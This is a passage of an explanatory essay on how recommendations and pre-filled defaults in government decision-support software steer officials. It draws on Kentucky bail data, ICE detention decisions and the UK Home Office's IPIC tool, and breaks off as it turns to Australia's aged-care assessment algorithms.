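# How AI Recommendations and Defaults Shape Decisions in Government Services

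## What it means for government software to set a default

Public agencies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, which patient a doctor sees first and who waits for trial at home. In most of these systems, a person still makes the formal decision. Typically, an official opens a file and finds an outcome already filled in, such as "approve" or "refer for investigation". The official can accept it and move to the next file by pressing one button. To refuse it, the official must open another screen, choose a different outcome and type a reason. The official sometimes does refuse, but over thousands of files is likely to choose the filled-in outcome more often than if the form had started empty. The software's *influence* is the difference between the decisions officials make with the recommendation and those they would make without it.

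A *decision-support tool* is software that scores, sorts or recommends while a person formally decides. Its *score* is the number or category it computes for a case, such as a high risk of missing a court date. Its *recommendation* is the action it proposes. An agency could pair the same high risk with detention, a reminder phone call or no recommendation. An *override* is an official's decision to depart from the recommendation. A *default* is what happens, or what stays selected, if nobody changes it. A recommendation that already fills the decision field is therefore a default. If it appears beside an empty field, it is only advice, though advice can also influence people.

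The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word *nudge* in a 2008 book of that name. They meant any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably shifts what people choose, without forbidding an option or much changing the economic incentives. They also required that a nudge be "easy and cheap to avoid" (quoted in Mills, 2022, *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge*). If overriding a default in government software takes ten minutes and a supervisor's signature, the default fails that condition and is stronger than a nudge by their definition, even though the official remains formally free to refuse it.

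### Four arrangements of software and decision-maker

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) orders decision systems by how heavily they rely on an algorithm. In the first kind, people decide without any algorithmic information. Kentucky judges set bail this way before 1976, when the state began to score defendants, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). In the second, the decision-maker receives only a prediction. Until June 2011, Kentucky's judges were told whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk, but were given no recommendation. In the third, a recommendation accompanies the prediction, as it did at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement when its risk tool could recommend that officers release a detainee. In the last, rules dictate the outcome, as in another Kentucky programme that automatically released low-level arrestees without bail.

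McKay notes that most public argument concerns the two ends, but the two arrangements in the middle are common and have high stakes. Moving a system from one arrangement to another can change many outcomes. Albright cites a study by Hausman in which immigration release rates fell by half after the agency removed its release recommendations. The agency changed its predictions at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from removing the recommendations. In Kentucky's bail courts, where the evidence is cleaner, a new recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright (2025) found in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* that automatic release cut total hours in detention by 43 percent and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points.

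None of this requires machine learning. Kentucky's score in 2011 came from twelve yes-or-no questions, each worth a fixed number of points, and anyone could have added them up by hand. The Public Safety Assessment is a pretrial tool that more than 40 US counties use. Its designers derived the weights from 750,000 observations, but computing a defendant's score still takes only addition. Sentencing guidelines, which are older than either tool, give judges an advisory sentence. Albright describes a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that used errors in calculating these recommendations. When a mistake made the recommendation too high or too low, it affected the actual sentence. The mistakes contained no information about the defendant, so the recommendation itself influenced the sentence, and it presumably would have done so whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network had produced it.

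### Whom a default can steer

Defaults in government software affect the officials who use it, but claimants, patients and businesses face a different kind, which determines what happens if they don't respond, such as whether a benefit renews or lapses, or whether an appointment is kept or given to someone else. According to *Warning! Checkmarks Matter*, a bulletin from NASWA, the association of state workforce agencies, many American states automatically enrol employers in UI SIDES, an electronic platform for unemployment insurance. Other states let employers enrol by ticking a box. NASWA advises those states to tick the box in advance, and considers it acceptable to make employers who want to opt out telephone or untick it.

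Few people may leave such a default even when the agency explains it. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a US federal unit that runs trials of government programmes, enrolled child care providers in a text-message service and told a random half of them why. Fewer than 3 percent of the providers who received the messages opted out, and the explanation made no detectable difference. The trial was a weak test, because only 1,096 of 3,268 texts arrived. The low opt-out rate is also hard to interpret, because some providers may have wanted the messages and others may never have read them.

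Members of the public who read a decision letter, a page of search results or a chatbot's summary often have no button to press. The default is the account they come away with if they read no further. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, makes this point about search engines, whose users could in theory go through hundreds of thousands of results but in practice visit the first page or two. This steering is harder to study than an official's clicks because readers leave no record of having accepted or overridden anything.

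### Why people keep defaults, and how often

Psychologists usually give three explanations for why people keep defaults. Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. People also read it as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice. And they treat an option that is already selected as theirs, so giving it up feels like a loss, and losses weigh more heavily than equal gains (*endowment* and *loss aversion*). All three apply easily to the official with the half-completed file. The alternative takes more typing, the agency seems to expect the proposed answer, and departing from it means giving up something that looked settled.

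*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) is the main measurement of default effects in general. This meta-analysis pooled 58 datasets from earlier studies, with 73,675 participants in total, comparing people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. That is a large effect for behavioural research, but it varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten were indistinguishable from zero, and two showed that the default reduced uptake.

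Jachimowicz and colleagues then had two coders rate how strongly each of the three explanations applied to each study's design. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like endorsements or like the status quo, though the status-quo result weakened under a stricter statistical method. Effort made no measurable difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues note that the pooled studies hardly varied it, so the result does not show that effort is unimportant in government software. Real institutions vary effort a great deal. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

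The measured effect of a default depends on what it is compared with and over how long. In an organ-donation experiment that *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts, 82 percent of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default and only 42 percent when it was not. But 79 percent agreed when they had to choose with nothing selected, so most of the gap came from the default of not donating, which lowered agreement. In a pension example, 86 percent of new employees joined a retirement plan that enrolled them automatically, against 50 percent when they had to sign up. Even a large rise in enrolment can add little to long-run saving. Laibson and Beshears (2024) studied nine American workplace plans and found that automatic enrolment raised it by just 0.6 percent of income, because people change jobs and withdraw their balances.

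Since 2022, researchers have been in serious dispute over whether published studies exaggerate the effects of all kinds of nudges. Journals are more likely to publish positive findings, so the average effect in published studies tends to be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, examined a large collection of nudge studies and found that the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04 after correcting for missing studies. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the corrected estimate was 0.12, with a range of uncertainty from zero to 0.43. They called the evidence for that group undecided. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reached a similarly negative conclusion about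 climate-related nudges.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on a blog about the reliability of research, objects that an average near zero can hide many real effects. The correction assumes that true effects are spread symmetrically around their mean. Since 91 percent of the observed results are positive, this assumption implies that a great many negative results went unpublished. The data are consistent with that, but also with most nudges having a small effect and some a large one. The objection seems right, and Maier and colleagues had already written that some nudges might work. The post's alternative figures, 0.26 and 0.44, are less useful than they look because they average only effects in the intended direction, and an agency choosing a new default does not know beforehand whether it will have such an effect.

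Government trials avoid part of the problem because there is a record of every one, including the failures. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) analysed 126 randomised trials, covering more than 23 million people, by two "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science inside US federal and local government. On average, a nudge raised the target behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in similar academic papers. In the version published in 2022, DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, which distorts results more when studies are small.

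The 1.4-point figure comes mostly from trials of letters, emails and reminders, and DellaVigna and Linos left out the only trial that changed a default, so it is not a realistic figure for defaults in government. They add that institutional constraints largely stop nudge units from changing defaults, which tend to have larger effects. The general literature suggests that defaults are probably among the stronger nudges, but 27 points may well be too much to expect from a new one, and the effect in any particular system is hard to predict.

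Nearly all of this research also concerns people choosing for themselves, about their own pensions or organs. Officials make decisions about other people hundreds of times a month as part of their job, and may learn to recognize when the software is wrong. It is unclear whether that experience protects them from being steered, and one recent experiment suggests it may not. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared an AI aid built around recommendations with one built around hypotheses. The recommendations did not make users better at telling cases apart, but did make them more willing to answer yes. People who knew the task well were more accurate overall, but their threshold for answering yes shifted just as much.

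### Is decision-support software itself a nudge?

Yeung, a legal scholar, distinguishes software that issues a decision by itself, such as an automated payday loan, from software that guides a person who decides. She argues that guidance software works as a nudge because it arranges information so that one option stands out. Her examples include predictive policing tools, which pick out the "highest risk" targets to help enforcement officials decide whom to inspect. She uses the word *hypernudge* for a nudge that constantly adjusts. A speed hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, whereas Google Maps uses live traffic data to recalculate the route when a driver misses a turn. A system like that can steer millions of people at once, each of them differently.

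Mills, an economist, accepts the concern about hypernudges but disputes that they are a new type of nudge. Personalisation alone does not make something a hypernudge. One American programme, for example, needed only a short script to text students different reminders about their financial-aid forms depending on how far they had got. Google Maps differs because its prompts keep changing in response to feedback. Mills therefore defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback. On that definition, anyone assessing a hypernudge has to examine the whole system, because no single screen will show what it does.

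Yeung's broader claim is the useful one for most of the tools discussed here. Kentucky's points table was not dynamic, since it stayed the same from March 2011 to July 2013, but it could still steer a judge. Mills lists burdens that hypernudges place on people, including the work of avoiding the nudge and the work of understanding it. An official using a fixed-rule tool with a slow override screen has both burdens.

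### Who sets the default

An agency can avoid pre-filled recommendations by leaving the decision field blank, but it cannot avoid defaults altogether. If nobody acts on a file, the claimant goes unpaid or the defendant stays in jail. Leaving the field blank is also a design decision. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, a review of the ethics of defaults, notes that designers make such decisions whether or not they are aware of it, including whether to disclose a default's purpose.

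Defaults are not bad in themselves. McKay explains that judges face pressure to be harsh, because releasing someone who then fails to appear is a visible mistake, while nobody will ever see the mistake of jailing someone who would have appeared. A standing recommendation to release low-risk defendants counteracts that pressure. Other defaults help one group at another's expense. *Algorithmic Nudging* (Schmauder, Karpus and colleagues, 2023) sorts nudges by whether they benefit the person nudged, society or the nudger, and describes a default that enrolled households with a green energy supplier. This served society's interest in cleaner power, but the households that stayed with the supplier were poorer on average than those that switched to something cheaper, so the poor paid more of the cost.

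The important questions about a default are who chose it and whether the people subject to it can see and change it. Kentucky's legislature set the bail recommendation in a law that anyone could read and a later legislature could repeal. A contractor who decides which button to highlight on an official's screen may affect decisions just as much, but no one votes on that choice, and there may be no record that there was a choice to make.

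## How a score becomes a recommendation, and why the recommendation changes decisions

Kentucky had scored defendants for decades before its legislature began, in June 2011, to recommend what judges should do with the scores. A decision-support tool turns facts about a case into a predicted risk, then compares that risk with a *cut-off*, the score at which the recommended action changes. People have to choose the cut-off, even when statistics supply the prediction. Once officials see the recommendation, they may also face different consequences for a mistake.

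### From a case file to a predicted risk

The prediction is an estimate of the probability, *p*, that some event will happen, such as a defendant missing a court date. Developers estimate *p* from past cases by checking how often the event followed when particular facts were present. Kentucky's pretrial agency did this with the state's own court records and turned the result into a checklist. In the version that Albright studied, a pending criminal case added seven points, while a history of drug or alcohol abuse and the lack of a verified local address each added two. The total ranged from 0 to 24. A pretrial officer converted it into a risk level (low for 0–5, moderate for 6–13, high for 14–24) and gave the judge only the level.

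The state's choice of weights affected which level a defendant received, and on March 18, 2011, it changed several of them. A defendant with a pending case, no verified address, past misdemeanour convictions, a missed traffic-court date and a history of drug abuse scored 10 or 11 (moderate) under the old points table and 14 (high) under the new one. The levels also show only how defendants compare with one another. A judge who hears "moderate" knows the defendant is riskier than someone rated low, but not whether *p* is 10 percent or 40 percent.

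### Choosing the cut-off

Suppose that detaining a defendant costs 1, counting the jail bed and the harm to the defendant, and that a missed offence, meaning one that detention would have prevented, costs 4. The units don't matter, only the ratio. Detaining costs 1 whatever happens. Releasing costs 4 if the defendant offends and nothing otherwise, so on average it costs *p* × 4. Detention is therefore the cheaper choice when *p* × 4 is greater than 1, which means when *p* is above 25 percent. In general, an agency should act when

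*p* × cost of a missed case > cost of acting

and the cut-off, *t*, is the point where the two sides are equal:

*t* = cost of acting / cost of a missed case

Better data can make *p* more accurate, but they cannot determine how bad a month in jail is compared with a burglary. Two people could use the same tool and agree with every prediction it makes, yet need different cut-offs. If one thinks a missed offence is ten times as bad as a detention, that person should set the cut-off at 10 percent. If the other thinks it is only twice as bad, the cut-off should be 50 percent.

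They could also disagree about what counts as a harm. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) counts detention as a mistake only if the defendant would not have offended. With the same weights of 1 and 4, this lowers the cut-off from 25 to 20 percent, because jailing someone who would have offended now counts as no harm. Whether it should count as no harm is also a moral question.

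Kentucky's legislature recommended release without payment for everyone scoring below 14. That covered 90 percent of cases, though judges had been granting it in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, and notes that a cut-off of 2 would have signalled that the state wanted them to be stricter. The legislature could have chosen any of these cut-offs without changing the predictions.

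Agencies often don't weigh these costs, because limited capacity sets the cut-off for them. American homelessness services score people by vulnerability and offer the available housing in that order. The cut-off falls where the housing runs out, so if ten more flats open, it moves down by ten people although nobody's need has changed. Virginia's legislature worried that a sentencing reform would overcrowd the prisons, so it asked for a tool to identify the 25 percent of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, for probation or a shorter sentence (Stevenson and Doleac, 2018). Choosing a share of offenders in advance fixes the cut-off without anyone having to compare the cost of a prison place with the harm of a new offence.

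### When a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

An official who disagrees with an agency's cut-off could apply a different one to the same prediction. A recommendation makes that harder if it changes what the official stands to lose. The judge in the earlier example assigns a loss of 1 to detention and 4 to a missed offence. If the 4 consists of blame, a law recommending release might remove 30 percent of it, because the judge can point out that the legislature advised release. The loss from a missed offence would then fall to 2.8, and the judge's cut-off would rise from 25 percent to 1 / 2.8, or about 36 percent. For a defendant with a 30 percent risk, the expected loss from release would fall from 1.2 to 0.84, compared with 1 for detention. The judge would now release defendants whose risk is between the two cut-offs, even though their predictions have not changed.

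McLaughlin and Spiess developed a more general model, in which the official treats the recommendation as a default that is risky to depart from. The official and the tool each have information the other lacks. A judge hears how the defendant answers questions in court, for example, while the tool draws on patterns in thousands of old cases. Detaining someone who would have behaved causes a loss of *F*, and releasing someone who goes on to offend causes a loss of *M*. The official and the tool's designer agree on both losses. But the official bears an extra loss, *E*, when a decision departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

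The official then applies a different cut-off depending on what the tool recommends. The right-hand column uses *F* = 1, *M* = 4 and *E* = 2 as an illustration.

| Recommendation | The official detains when *p* is above | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| None | *F* / (*F* + *M*) | 20% |
| Release | (*F* + *E*) / (*F* + *E* + *M*) | 43% |
| Detain | *F* / (*F* + *M* + *E*) | 14% |

An official who puts the risk at 30 percent will release the defendant if the tool recommends release and detain the same defendant if it recommends detention. In practice, the recommendation also gives the official information that may change their estimate of *p*. The table shows the recommendation's effect when that estimate stays the same. *E* can also differ between the two recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess expect it to be larger for releasing someone against advice, because that mistake is more visible.

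The main result is that as *E* grows, officials follow recommendations more often, stop acting on what they alone know, and make worse decisions by the designer's own standard. If *E* is large and the tool knows much less than the official, the agency would do better to show no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers have the tool give fewer of the recommendations that officials are afraid to override, and let it answer "don't know" in borderline cases.

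If officials treat the recommended action as their starting point, loss aversion makes mistakes made against advice weigh more heavily, even without audits or lawsuits. For an official who feels losses twice as strongly as gains, an offence by someone released against advice counts as 8 instead of 4. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a flat *deviation cost*, a burden such as a long form that comes with every override, right or wrong. If filling in the form is more trouble to the official than the mistake would be, the official will follow a recommendation they know is wrong.

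All this assumes that the official and the designer agree on how bad each of the two mistakes is. When they disagree, pressure to follow the recommendation can bring decisions closer to what the designer wants, even though some of the official's knowledge goes unused. Kentucky was closer to this situation, because the legislature wanted judges to be more lenient than they were.

### The test in Kentucky's bail courts

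When a judge sets money bail, the defendant must post a sum before leaving jail. McKay describes one defendant, Keith White, who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before trial. In Kentucky, a pretrial officer phones a judge within 24 hours of the booking and describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decides in a few minutes. Until June 2011, the officer could choose whether to mention the defendant's risk level. House Bill 463 then required the officer to report it. The law also recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for defendants at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

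This was a good test of whether recommendations do more than inform judges. Judges could already hear the risk levels, and the method of calculating them stayed the same from March 2011 to June 2013. If a recommendation only passes on information, adding one should not have changed judges' decisions. If it reduces the consequences judges face for a lenient mistake, lenient bail should have become more common below the cut-off and remained unchanged above it.

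Albright examined more than 130,000 first bail decisions from that period. The law was about 150 pages long and made other changes too, including requiring police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright dropped those offences from the data to keep the mix of cases comparable.

The first research design compares changes over time between defendants at low or moderate risk, who received the new recommendation, and those at high risk, who did not. The high-risk group shows what would probably have happened without it. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points more in the group with the recommendation, from a starting rate of 31 percent, an increase of about half. It rose at every score from 0 to 13. The increase was 14.8 points on a rate of 60 percent at a score of 0, and 10.1 points on a rate of only 18 percent at 13, just below the cut-off.

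The second design uses only cases close to the cut-off. Defendants with scores of 13 and 14 pose nearly the same risk, but after June 2011 only a score of 13 came with a recommendation of leniency. Lenient bail was then 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. The recommendation accounts for only part of this gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for a 13 and "high" for a 14, and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points. Judges granted lenient bail in 16 percent of cases with a score of 14, so this is an increase of roughly 40 percent.

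The law made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time, and part of the effect could be due to the prediction rather than the recommendation. Albright estimated how often judges had used the levels before the law by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Being labelled low instead of moderate raised the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent puts the effect of the recommendation itself between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 percent.

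A simpler check leads to the same conclusion. Albright looked at people arrested for a misdemeanour with a score of 0, about 7 percent of all cases. They had no record and a minor charge, so they were plainly low risk, and the label "low" gave the judge no new information. Their rate of lenient bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

The evidence that the recommendation changed decisions is strong, but the size of the effect is less certain. The data cover less than three months before the law, so the estimate of the earlier gap at the cut-off is noisy. The range of 30 to 40 percent accounts for the problem of unused risk levels but not for sampling error. The recommendation also came from the legislature, in a statute, and a judge might give less weight to a suggestion from a software supplier.

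It is also less clear why judges responded. The effort of overriding a recommendation can hardly explain it, since an override took only a few words on a call that was happening anyway. In the April 2025 version of the paper, Albright attributed the response to the recommendation reducing judges' liability for mistakes. The current abstract is broader and refers only to "changing the cost of certain decisions". Some judges may have thought they ought to do what the legislature asked, and the bail data cannot distinguish that from a wish to avoid blame.

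Other evidence suggests that blame does matter. Albright cites judges in New York who routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail killed someone, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had not been consistent with the man's risk assessment. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, who invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions when under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge who uses a score this way may have already decided, so the interviews are better evidence that scores protect judges from blame than that they change decisions.

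### How judges could be influenced and still refuse

Stevenson and Doleac studied the same Kentucky reform and were much less impressed by its effects. The default was to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but the median judge did so for only 37 percent of them. Some judges followed the default for more than 70 percent of these defendants, and others almost never did. If judges had always followed it, the share of these defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. Instead, it rose by four, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform.

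Both findings can be true because one measures how often judges follow the recommendation and the other measures how much it changes their decisions. Suppose the law recommends lenient bail for 100 defendants. Judges would have granted it to 31 of them before the law, and now they grant it to 46. They still refuse it to 54, so the *agreement rate*, the share of decisions that match the recommendation, is below half. But the recommendation has changed the outcome for 15 people, and this influence can't be calculated from the agreement rate alone. In the model, a judge who thinks a missed offence is twenty times as bad as a detention starts with a cut-off of 5 percent. Removing 30 percent of the blame raises it only to about 7 percent, so that judge will still refuse lenient bail most of the time.

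Another reason actual releases rose only slightly is that many defendants who receive money bail pay it and go home. Before the reform, 63 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released, about twice the share who received lenient bail in Albright's data. Some of those who newly received lenient bail would therefore have been released anyway, but they would have had to pay.

The later decline is harder to interpret. Stevenson and Doleac plot the release rate over time without a comparison group, so other changes in Kentucky may have lowered it even if the recommendation still had some effect. Judges may also have gone back to their old habits. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found a similar pattern in a large Texas county that introduced a risk assessment policy overnight. Bonds requiring no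 payment rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but neither effect lasted more than two months. An agency that evaluates a new tool only in its first weeks could easily overestimate its lasting effect.

Virginia's tool seems to have had little effect even at the start. Judges diverted 34 percent of eligible offenders from prison or jail before the state adopted it and 33 percent after. The median judge diverted about 40 percent of those the tool recommended for diversion. Stevenson and Doleac mention that some judges may have wanted to be more lenient but lacked local alternatives to prison, though diversion rates were also low in many of the state's most populous counties.

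### Removing a recommendation

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made nearly the opposite change to Kentucky's. Its tool could recommend that an officer detain someone, release them or refer the case to a supervisor. On June 5, 2017, the agency removed the option to recommend release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after that date and found that releases fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent of decisions.

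The tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, yet officers overrode that recommendation only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. Before the change, officers had overridden release recommendations well over half the time and detention recommendations almost never. We would expect this pattern if wrongly releasing someone against the tool's advice could hurt an officer's career much more than wrongly detaining someone against it. Judges are more independent, and not all of them behave this way. Hausman cites a study of criminal courts in which judges overrode 12 percent of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations.

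Hausman could not isolate the effect of the missing recommendation because the agency changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time. The agency also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, which removed another possible route to release. Albright's smaller estimate has neither problem, so it is more informative about the effect of recommendations.

Officers may also have been responding to a new administration as well as to new software. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020), which uses records from 2013 to 2019, found that they began to depart from the tool's advice in February 2017, four months before the software changed. A gradual shift would not by itself produce a sudden drop in June, so the change to the tool probably did matter, but it formalised a policy that was already under way. The Department of Homeland Security told journalists that it had removed the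 release recommendation to bring the process into line with a presidential order on immigration enforcement, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The change was not based on any new finding about who was likely to abscond. Hausman argues that agencies should announce such changes as they would any other change of policy.

### Judges facing election

If officials act partly to avoid blame, they should respond differently to the same recommendation when more people are watching. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested this with bail judges running in competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly after it their decisions returned to normal.

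The cut-off formula allows two explanations. An election may make any release that goes wrong more damaging to the judge. If the weight on a missed offence doubles from 4 to 8, the judge's cut-off falls from 25 to 12.5 percent, and the judge detains more people with or without a recommendation. Or an election may increase the extra damage from having ignored a warning, which an opponent could put in an advertisement. Stevenson and Doleac cite earlier research in which judges gave harsher sentences as re-election approached, so the first explanation is probably at least partly right.

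Either way, the added caution seems to have achieved little, since rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of electoral scrutiny will not lead judges to use predictions more effectively. Following the tool more often improves decisions only if the judge was wrong to depart from it before.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that how judges get and keep their jobs helps explain why recommendation-based reforms have such different results. Kentucky's judges have to win elections, while New Jersey's governor appoints that state's judges. Two successive New Jersey governors supported bail reform, and the jail population fell sharply after the state brought in risk assessment. However, New Jersey rewrote much of its bail law at the same time, so the comparison cannot show how much of the fall was due to appointed judges, the tool or the rest of the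 law.

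## How software makes a recommendation hard or impossible to refuse

A Kentucky judge could refuse the recommended bail decision by saying "flight risk" on a phone call that was happening anyway. Other agencies make refusal harder. Their software may require a typed explanation for each refusal, or give managers a report on how staff respond. In the strictest cases, the law forbids officials to choose anything except what the software computed. The people who design the screens or draft the rules usually choose these obstacles, and so determine how hard it is to refuse.

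Even a little extra work to reject a recommendation adds up when officials do it many times a day. Suppose a caseworker receives 60 recommendations a day. Accepting one takes ten seconds, but rejecting one takes two minutes because the caseworker has to enter a reason. If 15 look wrong, rejecting them all takes 27.5 minutes longer than accepting them. The caseworker can spend that time, but a backlog gives them a reason to accept recommendations they doubt.

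### What 8.6 million taxi tips show

Taxi tips offer evidence about effort that the large meta-analysis of default effects could not. *Defaults and Decisions* analysed 8.6 million tips in New York's yellow taxis, where the payment screen suggested 20, 25 or 30 percent and passengers had to opt out to leave a different amount. The study estimates both the passenger's discomfort at leaving a tip that differs from their own ideal and the effort of opting out. A separate survey asked people what they preferred to tip, so the estimate of their ideal does not depend on the amounts on the screen.

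The two frictions acting together account for 84 percent of the tendency to stick with the suggested tips, and neither could sustain it alone. For example, a passenger whose ideal tip is 18 percent presses 20 because it is close enough and entering 18 is a nuisance. The passenger would enter 18 if that took no effort, and would presumably enter zero if they had no ideal to live up to.

The estimates stayed about the same when the menu changed, which suggests that the menu affects what people do but not what they think is right. According to the study's calculations, adding a 15 percent button to the menu would give passengers 69 percent of the benefit of the best possible menu and reduce revenue by 5.4 percent. A designer can apparently remove much of the pressure of a default by adding one more easy option.

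The 84 percent figure probably does not carry over to officials, because it comes from consumers spending their own money. A passenger who doesn't care about tipping properly still has a financial reason to opt out. For an official who doesn't care about a case, accepting the default is quickest and somebody else lives with the result, so the effort of changing it could be enough to keep it in place.

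### Accept, reject or hold: the Home Office's IPIC tool

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It follows fixed "business rules" written by ministry staff and does not learn from data. Each rule includes or excludes records on certain conditions and proposes the next action to consider. A rule starts with the widest possible pool of records. Managers then use work groups and filters to narrow the pool to suit their priorities, and the software lists the remaining cases in order of priority. The Home Office says this saves staff from searching for the next record to work on, according to *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces Britain's data protection and freedom of information laws.

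A caseworker can accept a recommendation, reject it or put it on hold. The training guides require an explanation only for a rejection. They also set different time limits for changing a decision and describe reports that the tool produces for managers. The campaign group Privacy International announced a legal complaint about the tool in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*. The group regards these features as nudges towards accepting recommendations.

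The clearest example is requiring an explanation only for rejections, which makes rejecting a recommendation slower than accepting it. The requirement is sensible in one respect, because the people who write the rules need to know when a rule misfires, and they can learn this from the reasons caseworkers give. But they could learn as much without favoring acceptance if they also asked for reasons in a random sample of acceptances, which might reveal recommendations that caseworkers had accepted without checking. The hold option may reduce the pressure a little, because an unsure caseworker can delay the choice.

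The Home Office denies that the software makes decisions. It told the ICO that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that the department sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them and encourages staff to reject any they consider inappropriate. Staff who accept a recommendation must still enter the action in the main casework system to carry it out. The department also said that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant. It does not use IPIC to decide visa applications, removal directions or immigration bail.

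The further step supports the Home Office's case because it makes accepting a recommendation more work, which narrows the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting it, and gives someone another chance to notice a mistake. How much this protects migrants depends on whether that person looks at the file again, which could catch an error, or only copies the accepted action from one system to another, which probably won't. The absence of targets removes one source of pressure, but the typed explanation is still required. Privacy International and the Home Office both describe the design, but neither has measured how many decisions would have been different under another one.

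### How the public got to see the manuals

On 18 October 2023, a member of the public asked the Home Office what caseworkers see when IPIC makes a recommendation and how they are trained to use the tool. The ministry replied within weeks but refused to release the training materials, citing an exemption for information whose release would harm immigration controls. A late internal review upheld the refusal. The requester complained to the ICO in May 2024, and the ICO had to issue a formal notice to get a response from the ministry. On 1 October 2024, the Home Office released redacted user guides and a fuller version of its assessment of the tool's privacy risks.

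The requester wanted the redacted passages too, and argued that nobody could game the tool just by knowing its outputs, because a migrant would also need to know how much weight each factor carried and be able to change the facts about themselves. The Home Office replied that people could use the details to make their cases look unimportant, or to work out which groups it planned to target next. The ICO upheld the remaining redactions on 11 November 2024. The Home Office had to show only that disclosure "would be likely" to harm immigration control, the lower of two legal thresholds.

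The Home Office's argument is much stronger for the rules that select cases than for the layout of the screen. A person trying to avoid removal gains nothing from learning that caseworkers must explain why they reject a recommendation. The ICO also accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC as a tool that only recommends, but it was deciding whether to release documents and did not test how carefully caseworkers consider the recommendations they accept.

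Privacy International raised that broader question with the same regulator on 18 August 2025, this time under data protection law. Its complaint draws on a year of legal research, documents obtained by other campaign groups and evidence from migrants' lawyers. It alleges that migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review, and that they know too little about the tools to challenge them. According to Computer Weekly, the 94-page submission follows a successful complaint about GPS tagging. The ICO could forbid the Home Office from using the tools unlawfully. The case page, Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, showed no outcome in March 2026, and no ruling has come to light since.

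### The tool for reviewing GPS tags

The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. The Home Office makes some people on immigration bail, including foreign nationals with criminal convictions, wear a GPS ankle tag, and officials review whether each tag should stay on. The tool supports these reviews and computes a harm score for each person. The released forms have three versions, for people whose tag stays on, people suitable for a "non-fitted device" (a portable unit that they carry and use to confirm their identity by fingerprint), and people who already have one.

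The Home Office says IPIC plays no part in bail conditions. A tag is a bail condition, but a different tool informs the tag review, so this assurance does not cover it. Like a bail judge, the official faces more blame for removing a tag from someone who then causes harm than for keeping one on unnecessarily. A high harm score also stays on file, where a later inquiry could find it. The score therefore probably makes removing a tag feel riskier, although no one seems to have tested this.

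### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

In all these systems, an official can still reject the recommendation. In Australia, the people who assess older citizens for care at home can no longer do so. The country's Support at Home programme pays for services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening so that people can avoid or delay moving into residential care. Since the programme began in November 2025, two algorithms have determined how much support a person gets and how soon.

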